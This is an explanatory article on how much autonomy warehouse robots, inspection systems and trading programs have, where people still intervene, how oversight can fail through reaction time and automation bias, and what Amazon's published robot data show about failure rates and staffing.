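# Autonomous AI in warehouses, quality control and financial trading: what it decides, what people still do, and what goes wrong

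## What does autonomy mean in a warehouse, a factory or a market?

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that carry out decisions without a person approving each one. Warehouse operators use them to move and store goods, manufacturers to pass or reject products, and banks, funds and private investors to buy and sell securities. Many use artificial intelligence (AI), typically a model that has learned from examples to recognise objects, score images or predict prices. Others follow rules that a programmer wrote out in full. People usually still do some of the work, such as loading shelves, rechecking doubtful parts or limiting how much a program may trade.

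Engineers commonly treat autonomy as a matter of degree. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines it in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention, and adds that its degree can be assessed for a particular application. IEEE's *Autonomy*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association, also describes it as something that comes in degrees. Definitions differ on where the goal comes from. Of those that bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digitalisation, has collected, one includes the possibility that a system has its own goal, but several others assume the goal is given in advance. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, an unmanned system pursues goals that its human operator assigns; a storage robot, for example, does not decide what the warehouse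 stocks.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a decision without a person approving it. For oversight, it should be measured separately for each decision, since one machine may make dozens of different decisions in an hour. A more capable system is not necessarily more autonomous. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much autonomy a system has: a very capable program has little if it must consult its user before each step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs all day unattended.

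### The parts of a decision

An automated decision has four parts: sensing, choosing, acting and checking. When a robot stores an item, for example, a camera measures the item and the free space on a shelf, software chooses a compartment, an arm pushes the item in, and a second image shows whether it went in. A person could take part at any step, by scanning the item, picking the compartment, freeing a jammed item, or counting the items on the shelf a week later.

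On a production line, a camera photographs a metal part. Software scores the image for signs of a defect, and if the score is above a cut-off, a jet of air blows the part off the belt. An inspector may decide what to do with parts whose images are doubtful, or check the system's decisions by measuring some of the rejected parts again. A program that sells shares reads prices and the firm's holdings, chooses a quantity and a price, sends the order to the exchange and compares the confirmation with the order. A trader may instead decide how much to sell and leave only the timing to the program.

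Similar divisions are common in research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Within a single system, designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For finance, Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, proposes four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. The 2000 model has no separate class for checking. Checking is separate here because people can still do it after handing over the other three parts.

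### Automation and autonomy

Automation, in the narrow sense, means following a fixed program. A robot arm that lifts identical boxes from one marked spot to another repeats the movements an engineer programmed, and if a box lies ten centimetres to the left, the arm misses it. An arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a mixed bin has to choose under uncertainty, because it estimates where each object lies and which grip will hold, and it may be wrong. The German engineering academy acatech, quoted by bidt, reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that reach a set goal independently and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming.

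By that standard, much of what companies sell as autonomous falls short. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that most physical automation in factories and logistics "isn't actually 'autonomous' at all". He said that either a person steers the machine from a distance, or the machine follows painstakingly programmed instructions and can deviate from them little or not at all. This was Miller's judgement, and he gave no count of installations that would show what share of robots make any choices. The ISO vocabulary similarly classes a remotely steered manipulator as a "robotic device" that lacks some of the characteristics of a robot.

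Many systems combine the two. In the inspection example, a learned model produces the score, and a fixed rule turns the score into a rejection. A system that makes no choices can still act without approval, so simple systems need oversight too. For example, an instruction to sell a holding whenever its price falls below 50 dollars involves no estimate, yet it triggers a sale without anyone checking, even when a price of 49 is a typing error in the data feed.

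### Four places for a person

Under *approval before action*, the system acts only after a person agrees to the specific action. Under *supervision with a stop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. Under *handling of exceptions only*, nobody watches continuously, and people deal with the cases the system cannot finish. Under *review afterwards*, the system completes its work and people later examine all of the results or a sample.

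| Arrangement | Storing an item | Inspecting a part | Selling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A worker confirms the compartment before the arm moves | An inspector confirms each rejection | A trader releases each order |
| Supervision with a stop | An attendant watches the robots and can halt them | A line operator watches the reject count and can stop the belt | A trader watches the orders and can cancel them |
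| Handling of exceptions only | A worker frees an item that has jammed | An inspector judges the doubtful images | A trader decides on an order that the program has held back |
| Review afterwards | Staff count the shelf at the end of the week | A laboratory measures a sample of passed parts | Staff go through the day's trades |

An exception is any case that the system cannot finish or finishes wrongly, but the system may not alert a worker when it makes a mistake. If the robot's camera records a dropped item as stored, for example, no worker comes. Exception handling therefore needs either a reliable internal check or a later review to find what the check missed.

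Among other lists in the research literature, Feng and colleagues sort AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent turns to an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, so this role combines approval with exception handling. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

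One machine can fall under several of the four arrangements at once. The storage robot may drive while a supervisor stands ready to stop it, call a worker when a placement fails, and keep a stock record that workers check in a weekly count, while any change to its top speed needs a manager's approval. Miller describes a cart that a worker loads in the warehouse, that drives itself to the production line, and that another worker unloads there. He calls it "absolutely not 'truly autonomous'" but also useful. Its autonomy is easier to describe one decision at a time, since the cart steers itself and people do the handling. Gong's largely conceptual paper expects finance to develop similarly in the near term, with AI agents working as supervised assistants, monitors, and tightly constrained execution modules.

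### Can a person still prevent the harm?

Whether any of these arrangements protects anyone depends on how much time passes between the action and the harm, whether someone can undo the action, and how soon an error shows.

The first and the third belong together. Let *h* be the time from the action to the harm, *d* the time until the error shows, and *r* the time that a person needs to understand the error and respond. A person can prevent the harm only if

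d + r < h.

A driverless truck that turns into an occupied aisle may leave a second or so before it hits someone. An attendant watching a screen needs about that long to understand what it shows, so the braking has to be automatic. An item in the wrong compartment does no harm until a customer orders it, perhaps three weeks later, so *h*, the time before harm, is long. But *d*, the time to detect the error, may also be three weeks, because nothing looks wrong until somebody reaches into the right compartment and finds it empty. The long delay helps only if someone checks the stock in the meantime.

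When the inequality fails, the only remaining option is to undo the action, if that is possible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive it is to reverse in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A worker can move a misplaced item. An inspector can recover a good part from the reject bin, unless the line has already crushed it for scrap. A firm that has sold too many shares can buy them back at the current price, but this is a second trade and does not erase the loss on the first.

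A right to intervene, however clearly a manual states it, can't prevent harm that is complete before a person can react. Suppose a trading program sends one faulty order every millisecond and a trader needs two seconds to notice and press the stop. By then the program has sent 2,000 orders. The stop prevents later orders, which can avert much of the harm in cases where it accumulates. Protection against the first 2,000 has to come earlier, from an approval, an automatic limit that blocks the order, or a cap on how much the program can trade.

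The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act (*Article 14*, in the European Commission's version of 27 July 2026) covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article sets no reaction time, but it requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. On a natural reading, a button that nobody could press in time would fail that requirement.

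### How much work is left?

Oversight also takes staff, and a simple calculation gives the amount:

interventions per hour = actions per hour × share of actions that need a person

staff time = interventions × minutes for each

The first line gives the intervention rate, which operators may also state per hundred actions. The second gives staff minutes per hour of operation. Dividing that figure by 60 gives the number of people the work would keep fully busy.

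When a person must approve every action, the share of actions that need a person is 100 per cent, and every additional action adds to the work. When people handle only exceptions, the share may be tiny, but volume matters just as much, so a firm that halves the share and doubles the number of actions saves no labour. The minutes counted for each case should include finding out what happened and, in a warehouse, walking to the robot.

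The formula doesn't count the time a supervisor spends watching, ready to stop the system, even if they never intervene. Its result is also an average, so it doesn't account for sudden peaks, such as when a network fault halts forty robots in the same minute.

If staff don't have enough time for the work, cases queue up or each gets less attention. Approval can then become what Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping", in which disengaged users approve actions less carefully and let through some they did not intend.

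### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's output without examining it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and tending to discount information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Linda Skitka described an experiment with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. All of them had instruments, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the instruments were always right. The aid gave no notice of six of the 100 events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed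 it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated how often the aid gave notice of events, guessing about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. Automation can therefore be worth having even if it causes automation bias. The harm was concentrated in the cases where the aid failed, which are the ones an overseer is there to handle.

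Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students at a simulator. Aviation Today (2000) reported related trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Task design also affects how often people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more of the wrong ones. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. An inspector who has to fill in a form for every decision he overrules may well be similarly inclined to accept wrong decisions.

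People also err in the opposite direction, by overruling a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public, found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment tested only how participants responded to advice they received, not whether people notice a problem that the system doesn't flag. Where staff handle only exceptions, the main worry is that they will miss such problems.

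## What do warehouse robots decide for themselves?

Most warehouse robots make only small decisions. Central software usually assigns the job and the destination, while the robot's own controls determine how it moves, where it grips and when it waits. This division varies by machine, and most of the types in use appear along an order's route through an Amazon warehouse.

### From the shelf to the truck

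Suppose a customer orders a torch that is stored in a pod, a free-standing shelf unit that a robot can carry. A Hercules robot, which Amazon says can lift up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms), drives under the pod, raises it and takes it to a workstation. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper from Amazon's robotics division, lists the few actions a robot can take on such a floor: go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A central coordinator tells the robot which pod to fetch and where to bring it.

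At the workstation, a person usually takes the torch out, but Amazon also has a robotic arm, called Vulcan, that can do this. Amazon developed it for a site in Spokane, Washington, and now uses it in Hamburg too. Vulcan has far more to work out than Hercules. The order specifies the item, but Vulcan has to use cameras and touch sensors to find it in a tightly packed fabric compartment, and its software chooses where to grip it and how hard to push. When Vulcan stores goods, it also has to find room for them.

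Once someone has packed an item, the label on the parcel determines where it goes. Amazon's sorting arms, Robin and Cardinal, have to tell one parcel from the others in a pile and find a surface the gripper can hold, but they don't choose the destination. Neither does Pegasus, a small robot with a conveyor belt on top, which carries one parcel across the sorting floor and ejects it at the right chute. An arm called STARK lifts heavy totes (plastic crates) off a conveyor and puts them on carts. It has even less to decide, because the totes are much alike and always arrive in the same place.

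A free-moving robot, Proteus, then takes the loaded carts through the dock area. Because it works among people, it has to decide when to stop for them, a decision the other robots mostly don't have to make. Fortune (2022) described a company video in which Proteus casts a green beam as it travels and waits whenever a person steps within the beam's range. As with the driverless truck, the stop has to be automatic, since a cart can weigh nearly 400 kilograms.

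Loading a truck can be trivial if the robot only has to roll a cart aboard, which leaves it almost nothing to decide. Stacking loose boxes can be very hard because the robot has to choose where each one goes, often before it has seen the rest, and a poor choice in the bottom row may not show until the pile leans.

Managers still decide where people work. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes an Amazon pilot in Tennessee of Eluna, an AI system that predicts bottlenecks and recommends where to move staff. A bad recommendation has no effect unless a manager acts on it.

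### How a fleet shares the floor

Robots that carry shelves can be simple because separate software directs their traffic. *DeepFleet* represents a warehouse floor as a graph of marked locations, connected by the moves that the layout allows. Coordinating robots on such a floor has four stages.

The coordinator first assigns jobs, and the nearest robot isn't always the best choice. Suppose robot A is 10 metres from pod 1 and 12 metres from pod 2, while robot B is 11 metres from pod 1 and 30 metres from pod 2. Sending A to pod 1 leaves B with pod 2, and the two robots drive 40 metres in total. Swapping the pods reduces the total to 23 metres.

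The software then plans a route for each robot, normally the quickest one through the graph. Before a robot moves, it reserves the locations it is about to cross, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. *DeepFleet* uses this reservation rule in its simulation but does not describe the live control software in detail. If a queue or an obstacle makes the planned route slow, the software looks for another.

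Two robots are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the floor has nine squares numbered like a telephone keypad, with 1 to 3 in the top row and 7 to 9 in the bottom row. Robot A is on square 4 and must reach 6. Robot B is on 8, facing up the column, and must reach 2. Each robot's shortest route takes two moves, and both routes start with a move into square 5.

Suppose A reserves square 5 first. B waits one step, enters 5 as A moves on to 6, and reaches 2 on the third step instead of the second. B could also go round through 7, 4 and 1, but that takes four moves and three turns. If a turn takes as long as a move, the detour takes seven steps, so B should wait.

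If A breaks down on square 5, the direct route takes two steps plus however long the blockage lasts, and the detour is quicker once that exceeds five steps. The software needs a forecast of the delay to choose well.

Reserving squares prevents collisions but not deadlock. For example, robot A is on square 4 and robot B is on square 6 of an aisle one robot wide, and they need to swap places. If A moves to square 5, it will be waiting for square 6 while B waits for square 5, and neither will ever move. One-way aisles prevent this. Without them, a planner has to spot the conflict before either robot enters the aisle, or make one of them back out.

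Engineers have several standard methods for planning routes that don't collide. Prioritised planning ranks the robots and plans their routes one at a time, each around the routes already fixed. It is fast, but a robot low in the ranking may get a poor route or none. Conflict-based search first plans each robot's route as if the floor were empty. When two routes clash, it compares plans in which one robot or the other gives way. According to *DeepFleet*, methods in this family often do well with simplified robots but scale poorly once the model includes how real machines move.

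### What DeepFleet does

Amazon trained DeepFleet, a set of four neural networks, to forecast what a fleet of warehouse robots will do next. The training data was millions of hours of robot movements recorded in the company's warehouses. Each network represents the floor differently. The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its own state and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. The robot-floor model adds information about the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which every location is a pixel, and the graph-floor model treats it as a network of locations and permitted moves.

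For the test, the researchers kept back seven days of traffic from seven floors. They had each model forecast 60 seconds ahead and compared the result with what the robots had really done. One measure was the average distance between the forecast and the real path, after aligning the two in time. Another concerned congestion, which the paper defines as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

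congestion delay = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) ÷ actual travel time

If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 with no other robots in the way, the delay is 20 per cent. The congestion error is the difference between the forecast delay and the true delay, as a percentage of the true delay. With an error of 3.4 per cent, a model would forecast that 20 per cent delay as about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent.

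| Model | Parameters (adjustable values) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model performed best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots load and unload. A view of the immediate surroundings seems to be enough for most of the prediction. The comparison is rough because the models differed greatly in size, which the paper acknowledges as a problem, and in how much data they had seen. An average error of nearly nine metres would make the predictions useless for steering one robot past another, but it matters less for predicting that an area will be crowded in half a minute.

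All four models learned to reproduce what the fleet already did, and a perfect copy would include the jams. A forecast therefore saves time only if other software uses it to choose a better route or schedule. The paper lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended uses, but it describes the warehouse applications as still to be developed and reports no saving in travel time.

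The widely repeated figure of 10 per cent is Amazon's own claim, made in an announcement in June 2025, two months before the paper. Amazon wrote in part that the model "will improve" performance, and in part that the gain was already happening. It gave no baseline and has not published a measurement.

### A million robots

The same announcement marked the delivery of Amazon's millionth robot, to a warehouse in Japan, in a network of more than 300 sites. Tom's Hardware compared that number with the company's 1.56 million employees, most of them warehouse staff. In November 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, put the fleet at "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million", with roughly as many people in operations. That estimate is too rough to show how fast the fleet has grown. The figure of one million may also overstate the number of robots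 in use, since *DeepFleet* counted only "hundreds of thousands" of deployed robots in 2025, and the announcement does not say whether its total includes robots that Amazon has since retired.

The number of robots is a poor measure of autonomy. A thousand Hercules robots under one coordinator are closer to one decision-making system with a thousand vehicles than to a thousand independent machines. If Amazon adds another thousand, the count doubles but people approve the same number of decisions. A Vulcan arm adds only one to the count, but it has to decide how to handle each new item. The count also doesn't show how often robots need human help.

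Amazon itself calls only one of the robots in its announcement, Proteus, "fully autonomous". In June 2026, Proteus worked at 24 US sites according to The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026), or 25 according to Davey's Reuters report, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. On either count, fewer than one in ten of Amazon's robotic sites had Proteus.

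### Proteus with spoken-style instructions

In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version of its Proteus robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The existing version operates only in dock areas, while the new one can cross the warehouse floor, carry containers between workstations and help at delivery sites. Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said that a worker states what needs doing and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing."

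Priority matters most of the three. Robots have long planned routes, but the order of jobs normally comes from a coordinator or a supervisor. If a worker asks for the carts at door six to be moved before the next truck arrives, the software has to work out which carts the worker means and whether this job should interrupt another. It may misinterpret the request, and nobody may notice that a cart went to the wrong truck until the parcels arrive in the wrong town.

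How often this happens is unknown, and neither report gives an error rate. When Amazon presented the robot, the company was still piloting it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, so it is too early to say that warehouse staff direct robots by talking to them.

### Blue Jay

Blue Jay shows that an announcement is weak evidence that a robot will stay in use. Amazon presented it in October 2025 as a set of coordinated arms that would pick, store and consolidate goods in one place, replacing three separate robotic stations. Greenawalt reported that the company had taken it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems such as Robin and Cardinal. Amazon was testing it at one site in South Carolina and intended it to become a core technology for same-day delivery.

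TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Amazon had shelved the system in January and reassigned staff who had worked on it. On 25 February, Amazon added a note to its original announcement confirming that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations, though it would keep using the underlying technology.

When Amazon announced Blue Jay, it said the robot could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item the company stores, but it gave no failure rate or speed. A robot that can grip most types of item may still drop some of them or work too slowly to pay for itself.

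### How far have humanoid robots got?

Humanoid robots walk on two legs and can in principle use aisles and equipment built for people. By late 2026 a few were doing paid warehouse work, nearly all of it one simple task. The best-documented case is Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics. Under a multi-year commercial contract, it moves totes between stations at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics firm GXO. The site's process determines which totes move and where, and Digit has to walk, grip the totes, set them down and stop for obstacles.

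KultureGeek's *Digit*, an October 2026 report in French, gives Agility's total for the site as more than 100,000 totes since 2024. At 100,000, that is between 100 and 160 totes a day, or at best one every nine minutes around the clock. This is real work over a long period, but the volume is small.

The evidence from other sites is weaker. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) drew on the company's filing with the US securities regulator and reported Digit robots at nine customer sites, with more than 65,000 operating hours in total. In June, Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* had attributed the same hours to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", and a commitment does not necessarily mean that a robot is working there. The Robot Report still described Digit as in commercial trials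 that month. Some of the customers are manufacturers rather than warehouse operators. In testimony to the US Senate, Agility Robotics listed Schaeffler and Toyota alongside Amazon, GXO and the online retailer Mercado Libre.

The hours and the revenue both suggest a small fleet. Seven or eight robots running non-stop would log about 65,000 hours in a year. Agility's net sales in 2025 were 1.8 million dollars, which equals a year's rent for about 18 robots at the 8,500 dollars a month it plans to charge for its next model.

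Safety has also limited where Digit can go. The current model, Digit 4, works behind physical barriers, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler*, and has mostly handled totes. Its successor, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers. Sensors will detect people nearby, and the robot will go round them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller will trigger the response if somebody comes too close. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, selected customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and everyone else by the end of that year.

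Nearly all larger humanoid deployments are still only planned. GXO intends to bring Digit to two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027, but KultureGeek notes that Agility has not said how many robots will go there or what productivity it expects. In its filing, Agility forecasts about 800 of the new model in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. Koetsier has also reported that GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik. Amazon bought a humanoid company, Fauna Robotics, in March 2026, but Fortune (2026) described Fauna's robot, which is about a metre tall, as designed for homes and schools.

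## How often does a warehouse robot need a person?

Few companies publish how often their warehouse robots fail. Amazon has done so for one machine, a robotic arm that puts goods away in fabric shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 of the arm's attempts in a large warehouse and found that about one in twenty ended with an item on the floor or some other defect. The paper does not name the arm, but its job and touch sensing match those of Amazon's Vulcan robot. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reported that Amazon did not plan to use Vulcan more widely until 2027.

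### How the arm chooses

A person first takes each item out of a plastic crate, checks it for damage and holds back anything the robot arm can't handle, such as liquids. One worker does this for three robots. The rest of the items then wait in a 32-slot rack beside each arm.

A pod of shelves can have 52 compartments. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it and software estimates how much room each compartment has. This is difficult because translucent elastic bands cover the openings and soft goods give way when pushed. Estimates from the cameras alone were on average 36 millimetres too low.

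The software then chooses an item, a compartment and a movement together. The simplest movement, a direct insert, slides the item into an existing gap and takes about 10.9 seconds when it works. In a sweep, the arm first pushes a thin metal plank in beside the stored goods and squeezes them to one side. A sweep takes about 13.7 seconds and fails more often.

To compare the options, Hudson and colleagues calculate what each would do to the number of items stored per hour:

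expected rate = chance of success × (items so far + 1) ÷ (time so far + time for a success) + chance of failure × items so far ÷ (time so far + time for a failure)

In symbols, *p* is the chance of success, *N* the number of items stored so far, *T* the time spent so far, and *s* and *f* the times that a successful and a failed attempt would take:

E = p × (N + 1) / (T + s) + (1 − p) × N / (T + f)

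Suppose the arm has stored 20 items in 320 seconds, a rate of 225 an hour. A direct insert, which succeeds on average 91 per cent of the time, would raise the expected rate to about 227. A sweep, which succeeds on average 67 per cent of the time, would lower it to about 222, so the arm should insert directly while there are gaps to fill. Once the gaps are full, a sweep can still be worthwhile, because exchanging the pod takes about six seconds, during which the arm stores nothing.

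During the 100,000 attempts the arm used a simpler rule. It first tried the movements that had worked most often before, and matched the largest item to the smallest gap that would take it. In a separate trial at one station, a learned model estimated the chances and times for each combination and fed them into the formula. The rate rose from 307.6 to 326 items an hour, or about 6 per cent. Both rates are far above the robots' average over a whole month, so the trial is weaker evidence of their usual speed than of the improvement.

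The formula omits the time workers spend picking up dropped items, which matters for staffing. It counts every failure only as lost robot time, whether the item stays safely in the gripper or falls to the floor. Among direct inserts, a defect took the arm 10.2 seconds on average, while a harmless failure took 18.2 seconds because the arm had to return the item to the rack. The formula therefore counts a dropped item as a smaller loss than a harmless failure.

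### Giving up safely

Two checks let the arm abandon an attempt without harm, so it can try tight fits that would otherwise be too risky. After a sweep, force and position sensors measure the gap the plank has made, and if the item is wider than the gap, the arm does not try to insert it. During insertion, the software monitors the small conveyor belts inside the gripper for a stall and compares the gripper's opening with the item's width. If the item is still in the gripper, the belts run backwards to pull it back in. In both cases, the item returns to the rack for another attempt.

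The checks are less reliable for thin or soft goods, which transmit little force. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor. Force sensing could not easily have detected this.

Sometimes the arm also continues after detecting a problem. On 4.8 per cent of attempts, it failed to pull the elastic bands fully out of the way. It tried to insert the item anyway, because 60 per cent of such attempts succeed and trying takes only one to four more seconds. But a band can catch the item and fling it out, which caused 19 per cent of all drops. On those figures, roughly 15 per cent of attempts with a badly opened band ended in a drop, compared with about 3 per cent of other attempts. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change as Amazon installs more of the robots, and they are developing a model that decides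 when to abort.

### The 100,000 attempts

| Outcome | All attempts | Direct inserts and stacking | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Harmless failure, item kept for another try | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

Most defects were dropped items, which occurred in 3.77 per cent of all attempts. Items were damaged in 0.24 per cent. The remaining 0.82 per cent were problems such as an item sticking out of its compartment, which might catch on something when a robot moves the pod. The harmless failures only waste time, and Hudson and colleagues expect to reduce them from 9 per cent to about 3 per cent. They do not aim for zero, because an arm that never failed would have to leave many usable gaps empty.

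People labelled every outcome. The system's own item tracking also flags retries and drops, but the paper mentions no automatic label for damage or badly placed items. Those two kinds of defect made up 1,063 of the 4,830 defects, or 22 per cent. Some of them might go unnoticed in ordinary operation, when nobody checks each attempt.

In March 2025 the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, about 8 per cent fewer than the 243 that people on the same floor stored. Amazon had designed the robots to store 300 an hour. People were quick with small items but slowed down with large ones, or when they had to crouch or climb a step ladder. The paper estimates that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5 per cent faster and no longer need the ladders. It gives no defect rate for people, so the comparison covers only speed.

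### How many robots can one person serve?

These figures allow a rough estimate of the staff needed, by multiplying the interventions per hour by the minutes each takes. To store 224 items an hour with 85.86 per cent success, a robot has to make

224 ÷ 0.8586 ≈ 261 attempts an hour,

and with defects on 4.83 per cent of them, it leaves about 12.6 defects an hour.

Hudson and colleagues do not report how long a defect takes to fix. Assuming one minute each, every robot needs 12.6 minutes of a person's time per hour, so one person doing nothing else could serve fewer than five robots (60 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 4.8). To serve twenty, the person could spend only three minutes an hour on each. Each robot could then have at most three defects in 261 attempts, or about 1.15 per cent, which is less than a quarter of the measured rate.

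The result depends heavily on the assumed minute:

| Time to fix one defect | Robots per person at the measured defect rate | Defect rate needed for twenty robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 9.5 | 2.30% |
| 1 minute | 4.8 | 1.15% |
| 3 minutes | 1.6 | 0.38% |

Three minutes is plausible if the worker has to walk to the station, wait for the arm to stop, find the item, check it for damage and correct the stock record. A worker who collects several dropped items in one visit would need much less time for each.

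The estimate also simplifies in other ways. It combines a month's average speed with outcomes that may come from a different period, and it counts every defect as needing a person, although a slightly overhanging item might do no harm. It leaves out jams and restarts, which the paper lists among the interruptions the system must avoid but gives no number for.

The person also needs spare time to catch up after a busy spell. With four robots, they would be busy for about 50 minutes of each hour, so the practical limit is probably closer to four robots than five, assuming each defect takes a minute.

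Supplying the robots takes more labour than fixing their mistakes. With one worker for every three robots, twenty robots need nearly seven people to supply them and about four more to deal with defects. Storing the same number of items by hand would take 18 people. On these assumptions, the robots save about seven of those 18 workers, before counting the technicians who maintain them. Counting only the labour for defects would put the saving at 14.

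Such support work can cancel out the benefit of a robot fleet. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes a simulation in which people had to load each robot, receive its delivery, clean it and sometimes recover it. Going from one robot to four raised human support time from about 29 minutes a day to between 96 and 100, on the study's normalised scale. When the staff's schedule included this work, every fleet tested made more late deliveries than people working without robots. Hospitals differ from warehouses, and this was a simulation, but a warehouse plan that leaves out the time people spend loading and recovering robots would also overstate the fleet's benefit.

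### Picking with suction cups

Better predictions of success can reduce drops. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, studied a different Amazon robot, which lifts items out of a jumbled pile with suction cups. Software proposes several grips, and a model estimates from colour and depth images how likely each is to work. The researchers trained the model on about 275,000 earlier picks with known results. In tests on other picks, it gave a successful pick a higher score than a failed one about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for an earlier model that relied on features chosen by engineers.

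The new model then made about 17,000 pick attempts in a working warehouse over one week. Wang and colleagues estimate that, compared with the existing method, it could reduce dropped items by 41 per cent, "mispicks" by 38 per cent and cases of picking up several items at once by 2 per cent. They do not give the original rates. A 41 per cent reduction could mean a fall from ten drops per hundred attempts to about six, or from one to about 0.6. The number of people needed would differ tenfold between these two cases.

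Some kinds of failure are also more serious than others. If the robot fails to pick up an item but leaves it undamaged in its crate, little harm is done because the robot can try again. A dropped item may need a person to remove it or may get in the way of a neighbouring robot. If the robot picks up two items instead of one, the mistake causes further errors at the next stage. This last kind of failure hardly improved, even though it can be among the most serious.

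If the storing arm cut its drops by the same 41 per cent, its defects would fall from 4.83 to about 3.3 per cent of attempts, and one person could serve seven robots instead of fewer than five. This is only an illustration, because the two machines do different jobs, but even a large reduction in drops would leave the arm far from the 1.15 per cent needed for one person to serve twenty robots.

### What people still do at Tracy

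Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, employs people to handle these exceptions. Business Insider toured the site and published interviews with its staff in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) and Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* summarise the interviews. The site uses Hercules, Robin, Cardinal and Pegasus robots, along with about 200 Proteus machines that move carts.

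People free stuck packages and sort out routing problems. If a product has the wrong label, or the system lacks the information to identify it, a worker has to find out what it is and where it belongs. Damaged goods also need someone's judgement. People still load the trucks, fitting the parcels together to save space. Amazon is studying whether robots could take over loading in a project called Tetromino, but IBTimes UK describes the project as an early-stage concept.

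People also monitor the machines and send staff to equipment that has stopped. Briana Brager, who joined Amazon as a picker about two years earlier, now does this job, which is nicknamed "quarterback". She trained for it intensively for two weeks and then shadowed other staff. Her hours would add to the repair time calculated above.

Software can take over part of this coordination. *Eluna* (2026), a paper that shares its name with Amazon's staffing system, describes an AI agent that diagnoses faults in a warehouse's robotic conveyors, which operators used to do by reading dashboards and looking up the right procedure. The agent handled about 8,000 triggers at one warehouse and produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Specialists who reviewed its work found that it followed the procedures correctly, and that the remaining errors came from gaps in the procedures and poor data.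 The agent speeds up diagnosis, but a technician still has to make the repair.

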